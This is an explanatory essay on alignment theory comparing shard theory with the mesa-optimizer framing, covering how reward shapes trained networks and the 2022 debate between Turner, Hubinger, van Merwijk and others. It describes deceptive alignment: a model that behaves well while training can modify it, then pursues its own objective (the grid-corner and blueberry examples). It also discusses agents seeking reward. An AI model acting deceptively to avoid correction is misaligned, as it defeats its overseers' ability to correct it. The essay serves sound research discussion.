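# Shard Theory and the Mesa-Optimizer Framing: Can Each Side State the Other's View?

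## What were the two sides arguing about in 2022?

Shard theory and the mesa-optimizer framing are two accounts of how training gives an AI system its goals. Both come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The mesa-optimizer framing came first, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which gave the field much of its vocabulary for the next few years. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. That December, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner urged researchers to drop the older vocabulary's main division, between "outer" and "inner" alignment, for most purposes. Some people who used the division replied that his main point was what they had believed all along, and others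 thought he had taken a sound point too far.

Both replies depend on whether Turner described the older view correctly and whether its users understood him. That is easier to check than who was right, because both sides wrote under their own names and answered each other in public.

### How training changes a network

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (such as a camera image) into an output (such as a movement of an arm). A training program sets the weights, starting from roughly random values. It runs the network on some examples and scores the result. When the score measures error, engineers call it the loss. The program uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, then changes all the weights slightly at once. It repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times.

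In reinforcement learning, the program lets the system act without giving it ready-made right answers, then records a reward, a number that depends on how things went. For example, a person might watch a household robot learn by trial and error and press a button whenever it clears something off the floor. Each press makes the program record a reward. In policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the program then adjusts the weights to make the actions that preceded the reward more likely in similar situations.

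In the ordinary setup, training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights but never gives it to the network as an input. Turner pointed out that an engineer could overwrite the reward function between two updates and restore it in time for the next, and the trained network would be no different. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point, that once training has finished, the model's actions no longer depend on the score that shaped it. So the two sides agree on how training works but disagree about how to describe the trained network, and in particular about what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

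### The vocabulary of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what a system is optimized *to do* from what it optimizes *for*. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs and picked one that works, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, and good behaviour alone cannot establish this. They admitted that with the tools of 2019 it would be hard to tell whether a given network qualified.

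The training process is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer, and calls its loss or reward function the base objective. If training happens to produce a network that runs a search of its own, that network is a mesa-optimizer (the paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the standard by which it ranks its options is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores during training, and no programmer specifies it. Many trained networks will have no mesa-objective, because they will be bundles of well-tuned habits with no search inside.

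Suppose the household robot has a mesa-objective and ranks plans by how much dust will end up in its vacuum cleaner, an example from the 2019 paper. In the flat where it trained, the floor was the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleaned the floor and earned its reward. In a new flat, it vacuums up the soil from a potted plant. Hubinger and colleagues called such a model pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

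That is a failure of inner alignment, the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers wanted. If the person presses the button whenever the floor *looks* clean, a robot can earn its reward by sweeping dirt under the rug. This is an outer alignment failure because the fault is in the reward. Researchers went on to define both terms in several incompatible ways, which caused much of the later trouble.

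The paper puts the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations, on the assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big], \qquad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule by which the robot acts. Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ appears only in the equation on the right, where the model uses it to arrive at its policy. Two robots with different mesa-objectives therefore get identical scores if they behave identically in the training flat.

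Why would training produce a searcher at all? One of their arguments is about variety. Let an environment contain $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own policy. Let $P$ be the total optimization power that training can spend, $x$ the power that the finished model applies on the spot, and $f(x)$ what it costs training to build a model capable of that. Training must spread whatever is left over across all $N$ situations, while the model can throw everything it has at the one in front of it, so the power at work in each situation is

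$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

An extra unit of $x$, the optimization a model does itself when it runs, is worth adding as long as it takes less than $N$ units of optimization from training, where $N$ is the number of kinds of situation the model faces. The model therefore favors ready-made habits when there are few kinds of situation and search when there are a great many. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model full of questionable simplifications, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

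"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents deceptive alignment as one of the most worrying risks. A deceptively aligned model has a different objective from the one it is trained on, and behaves well because it understands that training will alter it if it scores badly. The paper gives an example on a three-by-three grid, where the base objective is to reach corner A and the model's own objective is to reach corner B. There are five runs, and only the first two can change the model. A model that heads straight for B is modified to pursue A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. Deception requires that the model's objective extend beyond the next update, that the model have some knowledge of the base objective, and that it expect the threat of modification to end. The robot that merely comes across a potted plant meets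 none of these conditions. A deceptive robot would have known about the plant all along and left it alone while the trainers could still correct it.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner began with people. In "The shard theory of human values", published in September 2022, they proposed that a person's values are influences on decisions that are built up by reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates this with a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward circuitry. Through credit assignment, the brain then strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a learned influence, which Pope and Turner call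 a shard, that favours similar choices in similar company.

The household robot goes through the same steps. It picks a can off the carpet, the person presses the button, and the update strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to pick up the can. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, sketched this as a rule: if the trash detector activates near the centre of the visual field, grab the trash. He conceded that real changes to a network's weights may not translate neatly into English. After thousands of presses the robot has a trash shard, which is active only when there is trash around. The same history might also have built a shard that favours the charging station when the battery is low, and perhaps one to do with dust. The account doesn't require a single objective above all these shards.

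"Value" in this vocabulary is another word for such an influence. Turner takes "I value doing well at school" to mean that, in a range of contexts, something in the speaker's decision-making favours plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates.

Several shards can be active at once, and they bargain over what the agent does. Each one favours some plans over others, and a plan that many of them favour is more likely to win. In Turner's example, a person who likes both apples and bananas drives to the shop once and buys both, rather than dividing the week's resources between the two fruits. By the same reasoning, a robot with a trash shard and a charging shard would take the route to the charger that passes the litter. Shards can also lose, as when someone whose dislike of spiders is active only when a spider is in view decides on reflection that spiders are interesting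 and gets rid of the dislike through exposure therapy. Turner did not want an AI's concern for people to be lost in this way. He supposed that in a very capable agent the bargaining might end in a compromise resembling one overall utility function, though he also wrote that he did not yet know how the more complicated dynamics go. This is the least developed part of the theory. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, from August 2022, describes the theory as a research program that aims to explain how the schedule of reinforcement relates to the values an agent ends up with.

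The two sides would ask different questions about the robot and the potted plant. Someone who thinks in the 2019 vocabulary would ask which objective the robot's search was using and how it differed from the base objective. A shard theorist would ask what the robot was doing when the button was pressed, which influences on its behavior those presses strengthened, and which of those influences the sight of loose soil activates. Either could have warned that a robot with perfect training scores might wreck the plant, but they would disagree about whether the mismatch was a fault in itself. Turner thought it was not. He argued, in the other side's terms, that human values are "inner alignment failures" with respect to the brain's reward circuitry, and that they are the only human-compatible values anyone has ever seen form. He added in a footnote that he no longer thought in those terms and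 was using them to communicate.

The two accounts use different human comparisons, which are easy to confuse. For Hubinger and colleagues, evolution is the base optimizer, the human brain is the mesa-optimizer, and a couple who decide against having children show how the brain's objective can differ from evolution's. They called the analogy evocative but said it would not survive intense scrutiny. Pope and Turner instead compare training a network to learning within one person's lifetime, with the brain's reward circuitry doing the training and evolution left out of the comparison. Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, introduced shard theory to his listeners in 2023 as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and learning within a human lifetime have in common.

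### The exchange in order

- June 2019: Hubinger and colleagues publish *Risks from Learned Optimization*.
- 14 July 2022: Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, begin a sequence of essays on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. An early instalment by Pope attacks the analogy with evolution.
- 25 July 2022: Turner publishes "Reward is not the optimization target", in which he argues that trained agents will probably not make reward their main goal.
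- 4 September 2022: Pope and Turner publish "The shard theory of human values".
- 2 December 2022: Turner publishes his essay against the inner/outer division.
- 19 December 2022 to 13 January 2023: three summaries appear, "Shard Theory in Nine Theses", "An ML interpretation of Shard Theory" and "Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims".

Turner had hoped that people would read the July essay and realize that inner and outer alignment were leaky approximations to what training does. By December he was calling this hope wildly optimistic. He reported that when he explained the point to alignment researchers, they tended to treat it as an interesting "Shard Theory Perspective", though he had meant it as a description of how the learning algorithm works.

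### Who stood where

Dividing the debate into two sides is a simplification. Pope and Turner are on one side, along with Charles Foster and Logan Smith, who share credit for the shard theory sequence. Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant introduced the mesa-optimizer vocabulary, but by 2022 the people who used it did not share a single view, and some had doubts about it.

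Hubinger also doubted the split between outer and inner alignment. Anyone who divides the problem this way assumes that designers should first look for a loss function that expresses what they want, then aim for a model that pursues it. In a passage that Turner quoted, Hubinger had already called this assumption "our biggest mistake" in formulating the terms. He had moved on to what he called training stories, which describe the model one hopes to get and explain why training would produce it. Turner liked these too.

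Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had said in an interview that he could not in general divide a system into an outer part and an inner part. He mostly used the terms "outer" and "inner" for one strategy, in which designers first develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has internalized it. Much of Turner's December essay argues against that strategy, although Turner said that he could not speak for Christiano and was not claiming it was Christiano's favourite plan.

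Richard Ngo was closer to Turner than to either of them. He had written that the objective function is a powerful tool because samples drawn from it shape an agent's motivations, but that it does not define those motivations. Turner quoted the passage in support of his own view and seems to have agreed with all of it. Rohin Shah compared the idea that training optimizes a network for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's step-by-step picture to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with.

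Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not clearly belong to either side. Turner and Pope both wrote long replies to his pessimism in early 2023, but his June 2022 list of reasons for that pessimism already included the claim that training on a loss function does not produce a model that goes on pursuing that loss function.

No single person can therefore accept or reject a restatement of "the mesa-optimizer view." The restatement has to be of one person's view, such as Hubinger's in 2019 or Christiano's in that interview.

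### Restating a view one does not hold

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a June 2011 Econlib post. He was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan proposed testing this by joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. A person passes if they can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan considered this a real symptom of objectivity, though not a perfect criterion.

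Caplan's version of the test is stricter than the short definition in Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests*, because his judges hold the view that the candidate is impersonating, while the definition refers to "outside observers". As one of his readers commented, a liberal posing as a conservative could probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives.

Steelmanning is different because it means building the strongest version of a view, whether or not its holders would recognise it. A friendly critic of the 2019 paper might decide that requiring an explicitly represented objective is a weakness, and defend the framing without it. The result might be a better theory, but it would misdescribe what Hubinger and colleagues wrote, because the requirement is part of their definition of an optimizer. A critic who learned the view from the steelman would then argue against a position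 they didn't take.

Nobody in the 2022 exchange could pass Caplan's test in its original form, because everyone signed their texts. The same problem came up within days of Caplan's post, when a libertarian blogger tried to write as a liberal. He later conceded, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), that this had not been a true Turing test, because readers knew his real views and were on their guard. With signed texts, the workable question is whether someone who holds a view would put their name to another person's statement of it, and there are three possible marks.

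A restatement of a view is *accepted* if the person who holds the view has endorsed it, or if it matches their published words so closely that there is nothing to correct. For example, "A trained network may or may not be a mesa-optimizer" is accepted because Hubinger and colleagues wrote essentially the same thing.

A statement of a view is *accepted with amendment* if the holder would keep the substance but insist on a change. For example, Turner nearly holds that "to say that a student values good grades is to say that something in her favours plans that lead to them". He would add that the influence operates in a range of contexts, which is important to shard theory.

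A statement of a view is *rejected* if people who hold that view would disown it. One example is "A mesa-optimizer is a little agent that emerges somewhere inside the network." People do say this, but *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) lists it as a possible misunderstanding, because the term refers to the whole network when that network is running a search.

If someone who held the view replied in public, the mark is based on that reply. Otherwise, it is based on a comparison with what they had published by that date, which is weaker evidence because people often turn out to have meant something slightly different from what they wrote.

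## What did each side claim about reward?

Turner made three claims about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*. As he later listed them, they are that reward is not by definition an agent's target, that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly try to optimize the reward signal. He numbered only two of them in the essay, and in 2025 he wrote that he should have pointed out the other, which runs through the whole text. People often answered one claim while he was defending another. Hubinger and colleagues had already made the claim about definitions in 2019. Their vocabulary conflicts with the claim about goals, and they left open whether reinforcement learning would produce systems that mainly try to optimize reward.

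### Reward is not the target by definition

Turner opened with a textbook's description of reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and he collected similar sentences from survey articles. Such sentences can describe the training program, which adjusts a policy so that it receives more reward, but readers can easily take them to describe what the trained agent seeks. Turner said he had believed that trained agents seek reward, even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

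Some theorems can encourage the mistake because they guarantee that an algorithm will reach a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Turner's example was value iteration, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward available from each state and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries of neighbouring states. A large reward anywhere therefore eventually raises the estimate for every state from which the agent could reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, the agent will travel there to take it.

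People's brains do not force them to become drug addicts. Turner explains that the theorems rest on conditions no real agent meets, such as trying every action in every situation. An AI that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. An agent that explores less may never try the drug, in which case the theorems give no reason to expect addiction.

Hubinger and colleagues had made the same distinction using the example of a bottle cap, which does something useful without aiming at it. In a comment on Turner's essay, Hubinger wrote that the 2019 paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward function. He made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as picking the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner had already granted this exception in the essay but thought it irrelevant, since he didn't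 expect anyone to reach advanced AI that way. Each could have accepted the other's version of the claim for trained networks.

### One update, worked by hand

The other two claims are easier to judge with the arithmetic of a single update in view. REINFORCE, one of the policy gradient algorithms that Turner had in mind, is simple enough to work by hand when there are only two actions. Suppose a robot comes across objects one at a time and either grabs each one ($a = 1$) or leaves it ($a = 0$). It describes an object by features $x_i$, which are 1 when present and 0 when absent, and it has a weight $w_i$ for each feature. The probability that it grabs the object is

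$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i x_i}}.$$

After the robot acts, the training program changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha \, r \, (a - p)\, x_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $r$ is the reward. The factor $(a - p)\,x_i$ is the derivative of the log-probability of the action that the robot took. A positive reward therefore makes that action more likely when the same features come up again, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

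All the weights start at 0, so $p = 0.5$, and the step size is 1. The robot meets a gold coin, which has the features "coin" and "round". It happens to grab the coin and gets a reward of 1. Each of the two weights rises by $1 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 1 = 0.5$. The robot will now grab the next coin with probability 0.73. It will also grab a silver disc, which is round but isn't a coin, with probability about 0.62.

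The designer wanted coins, but the update strengthened "round" exactly as much as "coin", because both were present when the reward came. The 2019 paper makes the same point about proxies. The coin robot has no mesa-objective, because it doesn't search through plans. But like the robot that learned to collect dust and then emptied the plant pot, it goes wrong because its training never separated what the designer wanted from other things that were present at the same time.

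We can add a third feature, "this earns reward", which is present only if the network represents that grabbing the object will bring reward. If this feature was absent when the robot grabbed the coin, then $x_i = 0$ and its weight stays at 0, however large the reward. If it was present, its weight rises by 0.5, as the others do.

Turner illustrates this point about reinforcement with someone who eats pizza with friends after thinking, for example, that the shop is nearby and the evening will be fun. The reward makes those thoughts more likely to lead to pizza next time. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same reward would make them care slightly more about reward. Even then, it would also strengthen their ordinary thoughts about shops and friends, just as reward strengthens the weights for "coin" and "round".

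### Reward functions do not represent goals

In the update rule, reward only multiplies the step size. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.5 changes the weights exactly as a reward of 1 with a step size of 1 does, so the robot doesn't learn from the number how good a coin is.

Turner argued that utility functions and rewards are different types of thing. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while rewards make up a schedule of reinforcement. He thought most practitioners confused the two and took the reward for a clean room to express how good a clean room is. The main exception he named was reward shaping, in which engineers reward intermediate steps to help an agent learn. An engineer might reward a robot for moving towards the trash without thinking it is good to be near trash.

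Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, commented on Turner's essay that its basic conceptual point seemed to be "entirely contained" in that paper, and asked Turner to state briefly what was different. Turner replied that van Merwijk had picked up only the half about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The other half was that reward functions and utility functions are different kinds of object. Turner said he had skimmed the 2019 paper again and found that it consistently called reward functions "objectives".

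Van Merwijk answered by writing out two statements and asking whether there was any difference between them. In the first, a reward function *is* an objective function, but it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations already in the model, and it doesn't encode the model's goal. In the second, a reward function *is not* an objective function, and the rest is the same. He thought anyone who accepted the part about reinforcement would learn nothing more about training from being told to drop the word "objective".

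Turner rejected the first version. He compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. He also asked where the paper had made the point about reinforcement, since he remembered mostly arguments about what training selects for.

In a much later reply, van Merwijk pointed to the argument about deception. A deceptive model keeps its own objective because it understands the training process and behaves in a way that gets its existing computations reinforced. Van Merwijk said the argument would make no sense to anyone who lacked that picture of training. This is good evidence that the 2019 group understood the point, but it doesn't show that a reader could have learned it from them, and van Merwijk granted that the paper had not communicated it well. Turner said he fully believed they had "good implicit models" of it, but he still thought he would have written the paper differently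 had he absorbed the lesson. Van Merwijk objected to "implicit" and said they had understood it very explicitly.

Two texts from 2019 support the view that the idea was already around. In his essay "Utility ≠ Reward", Vladimir Mikulik, another of Hubinger's co-authors, distinguished being optimized *by* a reward from optimizing *for* it. Turner cited the essay in a footnote and said he was going further by denying that reward encodes a goal at all. When he reread it during the argument, he was pleasantly surprised and raised his estimate of how many people had already understood his point before he made it. Another commenter quoted Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which Drexler wrote that the rewards in some reinforcement learning systems are signals that guide training, not sources of value to the agents. This is very close to what Turner considered his own contribution,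 although Drexler made the point only briefly.

The remaining dispute is about the word "objective", but it has some practical content. Hubinger defended the word because reward functions often are structured as objectives, and van Merwijk added that a designer may use a reward function to encode a task. Turner replied that people who write down rewards in this way are misleading themselves about the problem. He proposed calling the base objective a "cognitive-update-generator", a term that has not caught on. Turner would accept van Merwijk's first statement if its opening clause were removed.

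### Trained agents will not mainly pursue reward

Hubinger and colleagues made no such prediction. Their framework has room for aligned and pseudo-aligned models, and for networks with no objective at all.

Turner's prediction is also hard to translate into Hubinger and colleagues' terms. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it, whereas a mesa-optimizer must search and have an explicit objective. "Pursuing the base objective" is ambiguous too. If the reward function gives reward for trash in the bin, a robot could share that objective perfectly and keep binning trash after someone had disconnected the reward button. Hubinger and colleagues could call this robot aligned with the base objective, but it would not be a reward optimizer in Turner's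 sense.

Turner gave two main reasons for his prediction. First, he argued that nothing makes thoughts about reward especially likely early in training. Nobody expects a robot that learns to bin trash in a blue room to end up caring about blue walls, and he saw no better reason to expect it to care about reward. Second, he thought that once the robot has values and understands its own training, it would leave its reward button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and so reduce how much trash it binned in future. He advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee this effect, as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. He did expect agents to have weaker, secondary values concerned with reward, as some people do.

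Christiano objected, though he agreed that policies learned by reinforcement are probably not purely optimizing anything. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, and that gradient descent will tend to find the better-scoring policy. The soundness of such arguments from selection became a separate dispute. His more specific point was that reward and task completion diverge even in ordinary training, unless the designers take extraordinary care with the reward signal.

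The coin robot can illustrate the worry. Suppose that "this earns reward" was present when it grabbed the first coin, so that the weights on "coin", "round" and "this earns reward" are all 0.5. The robot would now grab an unrewarded coin with probability 0.73, and an object whose only feature is "this earns reward" with probability 0.62. It then grabs a counterfeit, which has the features "coin" and "round" but not "this earns reward", and receives a reward of −1. The weights on "coin" and "round" each fall by about 0.27, to 0.23, while the weight on "this earns reward" stays at 0.5. After this update, the robot would grab an unrewarded coin with probability 0.61, slightly less than the 0.62 for the object that only earns reward.

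This works only because the reward feature was already there, and Christiano attacked that assumption too. He asked why, on Turner's account, the language model GPT-3 ever began to represent the meanings of words, since it did not do so at the start of training and gradient descent had no such representation to strengthen. The coin robot cannot develop new features because its list is fixed, whereas a deep network builds and changes its own features during training.

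Turner first answered that an update makes small changes that depend on the network's existing weights. A network learning to get through a maze has to distinguish exits from walls to choose its turns, so he expected it to develop features for both. It has no similar need for a feature that tracks where the reward is stored in the computer's memory.

On 15 November 2022, however, he corrected the essay. It had said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He now wrote that this isn't true in general, even of policy gradient methods, and said instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations and so carves "cognitive grooves" into the agent. He told Christiano that his earlier emphasis had been imprecise or wrong for reasons like the one about GPT-3. The correction weakens the case against reward-seeking, because a network that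 starts with no representation of reward could acquire one in training, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

Turner put more weight on exploration. He asked Christiano to imagine a reflective agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent predicts that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and therefore collect fewer raspberries. It stays out of the maze, so training never teaches it to seek blueberries. A commenter replied that an agent able to foresee the update would also foresee the reward and pursue it. He offered to bet that EfficientZero, a learning program that plans with a predictive model, would take the blueberry.

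The deceptive agent described in 2019 would eat the blueberry to protect its taste for raspberries, which is the same reason Turner's agent avoids it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, suggested that the two sides were imagining different kinds of training. Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind a program that updates the agent after a whole episode and compares complete policies, as evolution does with organisms. An agent that scores badly in that kind of training is replaced, whatever it values. Byrnes was thinking of learning during the agent's life, where eating the blueberry strengthens the desire for blueberries, much as taking a drug strengthens the desire for the drug. The disagreement remains even when each view is put in the other's terms, because careful users of the two pictures would predict opposite behaviour from the same agent.

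Turner narrowed the essay again on 18 September 2023, when he added a note that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods adjust the policy without learning to predict what each action will lead to. In October 2024 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that the essay was wrong even about these methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself predicts the results of its actions.

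In his example, there are two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it even if someone swaps the rewards after training. But a network with a memory, trained by the same method and given its reward history as an input, will pull the wrong lever about five times after a swap and then switch, with no further training. This refutes the claim that a model-free algorithm cannot produce a network that tracks reward. It is weaker evidence against Turner's own prediction, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between getting reward and doing the task.

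### Whom Turner was answering

In the essay, Turner attributed the mistake to "many people", including the textbook's authors. He later said he had been answering writers who assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, and he gave Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" as an example. The list is an imperfect example, since it rejects the equivalent assumption about loss functions.

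Turner had a clearer case in Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In a retrospective comment on the essay, Turner recalled questioning Bengio after a talk at an alignment workshop and finding him incredulous that anyone would disagree. A reader suggested that Bengio might only have meant that training looks for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained policies themselves seek high reward, though he said Bengio later seemed to retreat from this. The only account of the conversation is Turner's.

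Many people who replied in 2022 did not hold the definitional view, and they had some reason to think Turner was talking about them. He told readers to stop worrying about finding outer objectives that are safe to maximize. He also wrote, in the version Ngo quoted, that in his ontology "there's only an inner alignment problem", which sounds like a verdict on the division between inner and outer alignment. The sentence now reads "there's only one question". Turner admitted in the comments that he had left it ambiguous whether he thought other researchers were mistaken, because he expected them to get defensive if he said so.

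The essay strongly reminded Ngo of a change of mind he had gone through himself, but he thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly. He thought that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, and that Turner should first have looked for readings of their work consistent with his point. Ngo asked whether the essay implied any specific disagreement with a threat model that Ajeya Cotra had recently published. He also objected that Turner, by denying that reward "magically" creates thoughts about reward and reinforces them, implied that this was the standard position. Turner changed "magically" to "automatically".

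Turner did not accept that most people already understood this point. He said that a senior researcher had made the mistake in private correspondence and later acknowledged it, and that Shah regularly had to explain the point. He also cited "Reward is Enough", in which Richard Sutton and other prominent researchers proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce most of the attributes of intelligence. Turner had searched for fifteen minutes without finding one expert who objected that reward is not the optimization target.

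One participant suggested always specifying whether one means the optimization target of the learning *algorithm* or of the learned *policy*. The participant thought most experts would probably give sensible answers once that distinction was made. The paper's summary was also compatible with everything Turner had claimed, because reward can drive an algorithm to produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the resulting policy cares about reward. Turner reread the paper, found he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment. He wrote that he had not been putting enough effort into "favorably interpreting existing discourse", but he still thought Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points.

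In a review posted under Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi recalled that he had first met inner alignment in the 2019 paper and could repeat its terms without really understanding them. He understood the idea some months later, when he read Turner. His experience gives some support to both van Merwijk's claim that the two texts share a central idea and Turner's claim that people could read the older one without understanding it. Järviniemi later worried that his review might mislead people in another way, and added that reward-seeking behaviour is entirely compatible with the essay's basic point.

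### A statement both sides could sign

Byrnes said that if he had written the essay, he would have put the word "necessarily" into its claim that agents won't try to maximize reward. The writer of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an essay from May 2023, likewise called Turner's two numbered claims true and important but preferred a narrower wording. With Byrnes's adverb and the part of van Merwijk's two statements that was the same in both, one gets something like this:

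In policy gradient training, reward changes a network's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. The trained network may not pursue reward, and we can't infer from the reward function what goals, if any, the network has.

Nobody has asked the people concerned whether they accept this wording, but each half is close to something they wrote or accepted. The wording leaves out whether to call reward an objective, and it gives no probability. Christiano and Turner could both accept it while Christiano expects capable systems to seek reward and Turner expects that they mostly won't.

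Turner and Ngo came closer to agreement on what a designer should do about reward than their opening comments suggested. Ngo considered better reward functions one of the very few tools available for shaping how an agent thinks, and called it an overcorrection to treat inner misalignment as the only problem. Turner answered that he had relatively little idea how to improve a reward function, because he didn't know which rewards produce which kinds of thinking. Ngo replied that nobody needs to know all of that to suspect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Turner agreed, but he doubted more ambitious schemes such as amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge what to reward, because he didn't see how anyone would know that the resulting rewards produced better thinking in the agent. Ngo answered that the assistants could start by helping to catch the agent's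 lies.

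## What did each side mean by a goal?

Both sides used "goal" for something inside the trained network, but defined it differently. Hubinger and colleagues defined a mesa-objective as "whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer is using to select between different possible outputs". Turner preferred "values", and wrote in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that "values are decision-influences (also known as shards)". CHAI's summary describes these influences as "contextually activated". A network that runs no search can therefore have many shards without having a mesa-objective.

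An example from the 2019 paper shows the difference. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns reward for reaching a door. Then it enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues thought it might go to the blue doors, go to the red objects, or fail to generalize at all. A shard theorist would add that training may have strengthened one influence towards doors and another towards red things. The agent's behavior would then depend on which influence the new maze activates.

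The two ideas are closer than this makes them sound. Suppose that an agent in context $c$ scores a plan $p$ by adding up its shards (neither side wrote this formula, and it is only a way to compare them):

$$S(p, c) = \sum_i a_i(c)\, v_i(p)$$

Here $v_i(p)$ is how much shard $i$ favours plan $p$, and $a_i(c)$ is how active that shard is in context $c$. If the activations never change, $S$ is a single objective with many terms, and a network that explicitly searched for plans with a high $S$ would be a mesa-optimizer. If they do change, the agent ranks the same plans differently in different contexts. One could still call $S$ an objective with the context as an input, but it would no longer specify which outcomes the agent prefers overall. Real shards would probably be messier than the formula, since Turner called "value strength" a loose abstraction and doubted that it has only one dimension.

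### What each side took the other to mean

Shard theorists often took the older framing to predict that a trained AI will have one explicit utility function over outcomes. Turner's December essay includes a dialogue with an imaginary defender of outer alignment, who says that any sensible agent maximizes expected utility and asks, "Unless you think we won't get an EU maximizer?"

This reading overstates the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that there "need not always be a mesa-objective", and they thought most organisms, including plants, just follow heuristics that evolution selected. A search can also rank outputs or policies, not only outcomes. The reading fits better if limited to mesa-optimizers, which by definition have an explicit objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect *coherent* objectives, but add that search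 may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. They would accept "a mesa-optimizer has an explicit objective, which we assume is coherent" but not "trained networks have utility functions".

Hubinger and colleagues also used the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Even a brick arguably has one, namely behaving like a brick. An agent made entirely of shards has one too, so someone can say it "has a utility function" without claiming anything about how it works inside.

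The single-objective reading doesn't fit even Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of shard theory's firmest critics. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, he denied believing that a practical AI must be cleanly organized around one objective. He expected the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess". If such an AI could force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, he thought it would usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing an objective, even while its internal organization was still settling.

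Critics also misread shards. Soares called them "little correlates-of-training-objectives", and Turner asked what this added to the description of a shard as an influence on decisions. The phrase is fair as a claim about where a shard came from, and Turner could accept it as that, because a robot has a trash shard only if picking up trash went along with reward. He could not accept it as a claim about what the shard is for, and it misleads if it suggests that the robot is aiming at reward and missing. Someone's fondness for a friend also goes along with activity in their reward circuitry, but the friend isn't a stand-in for that activity.

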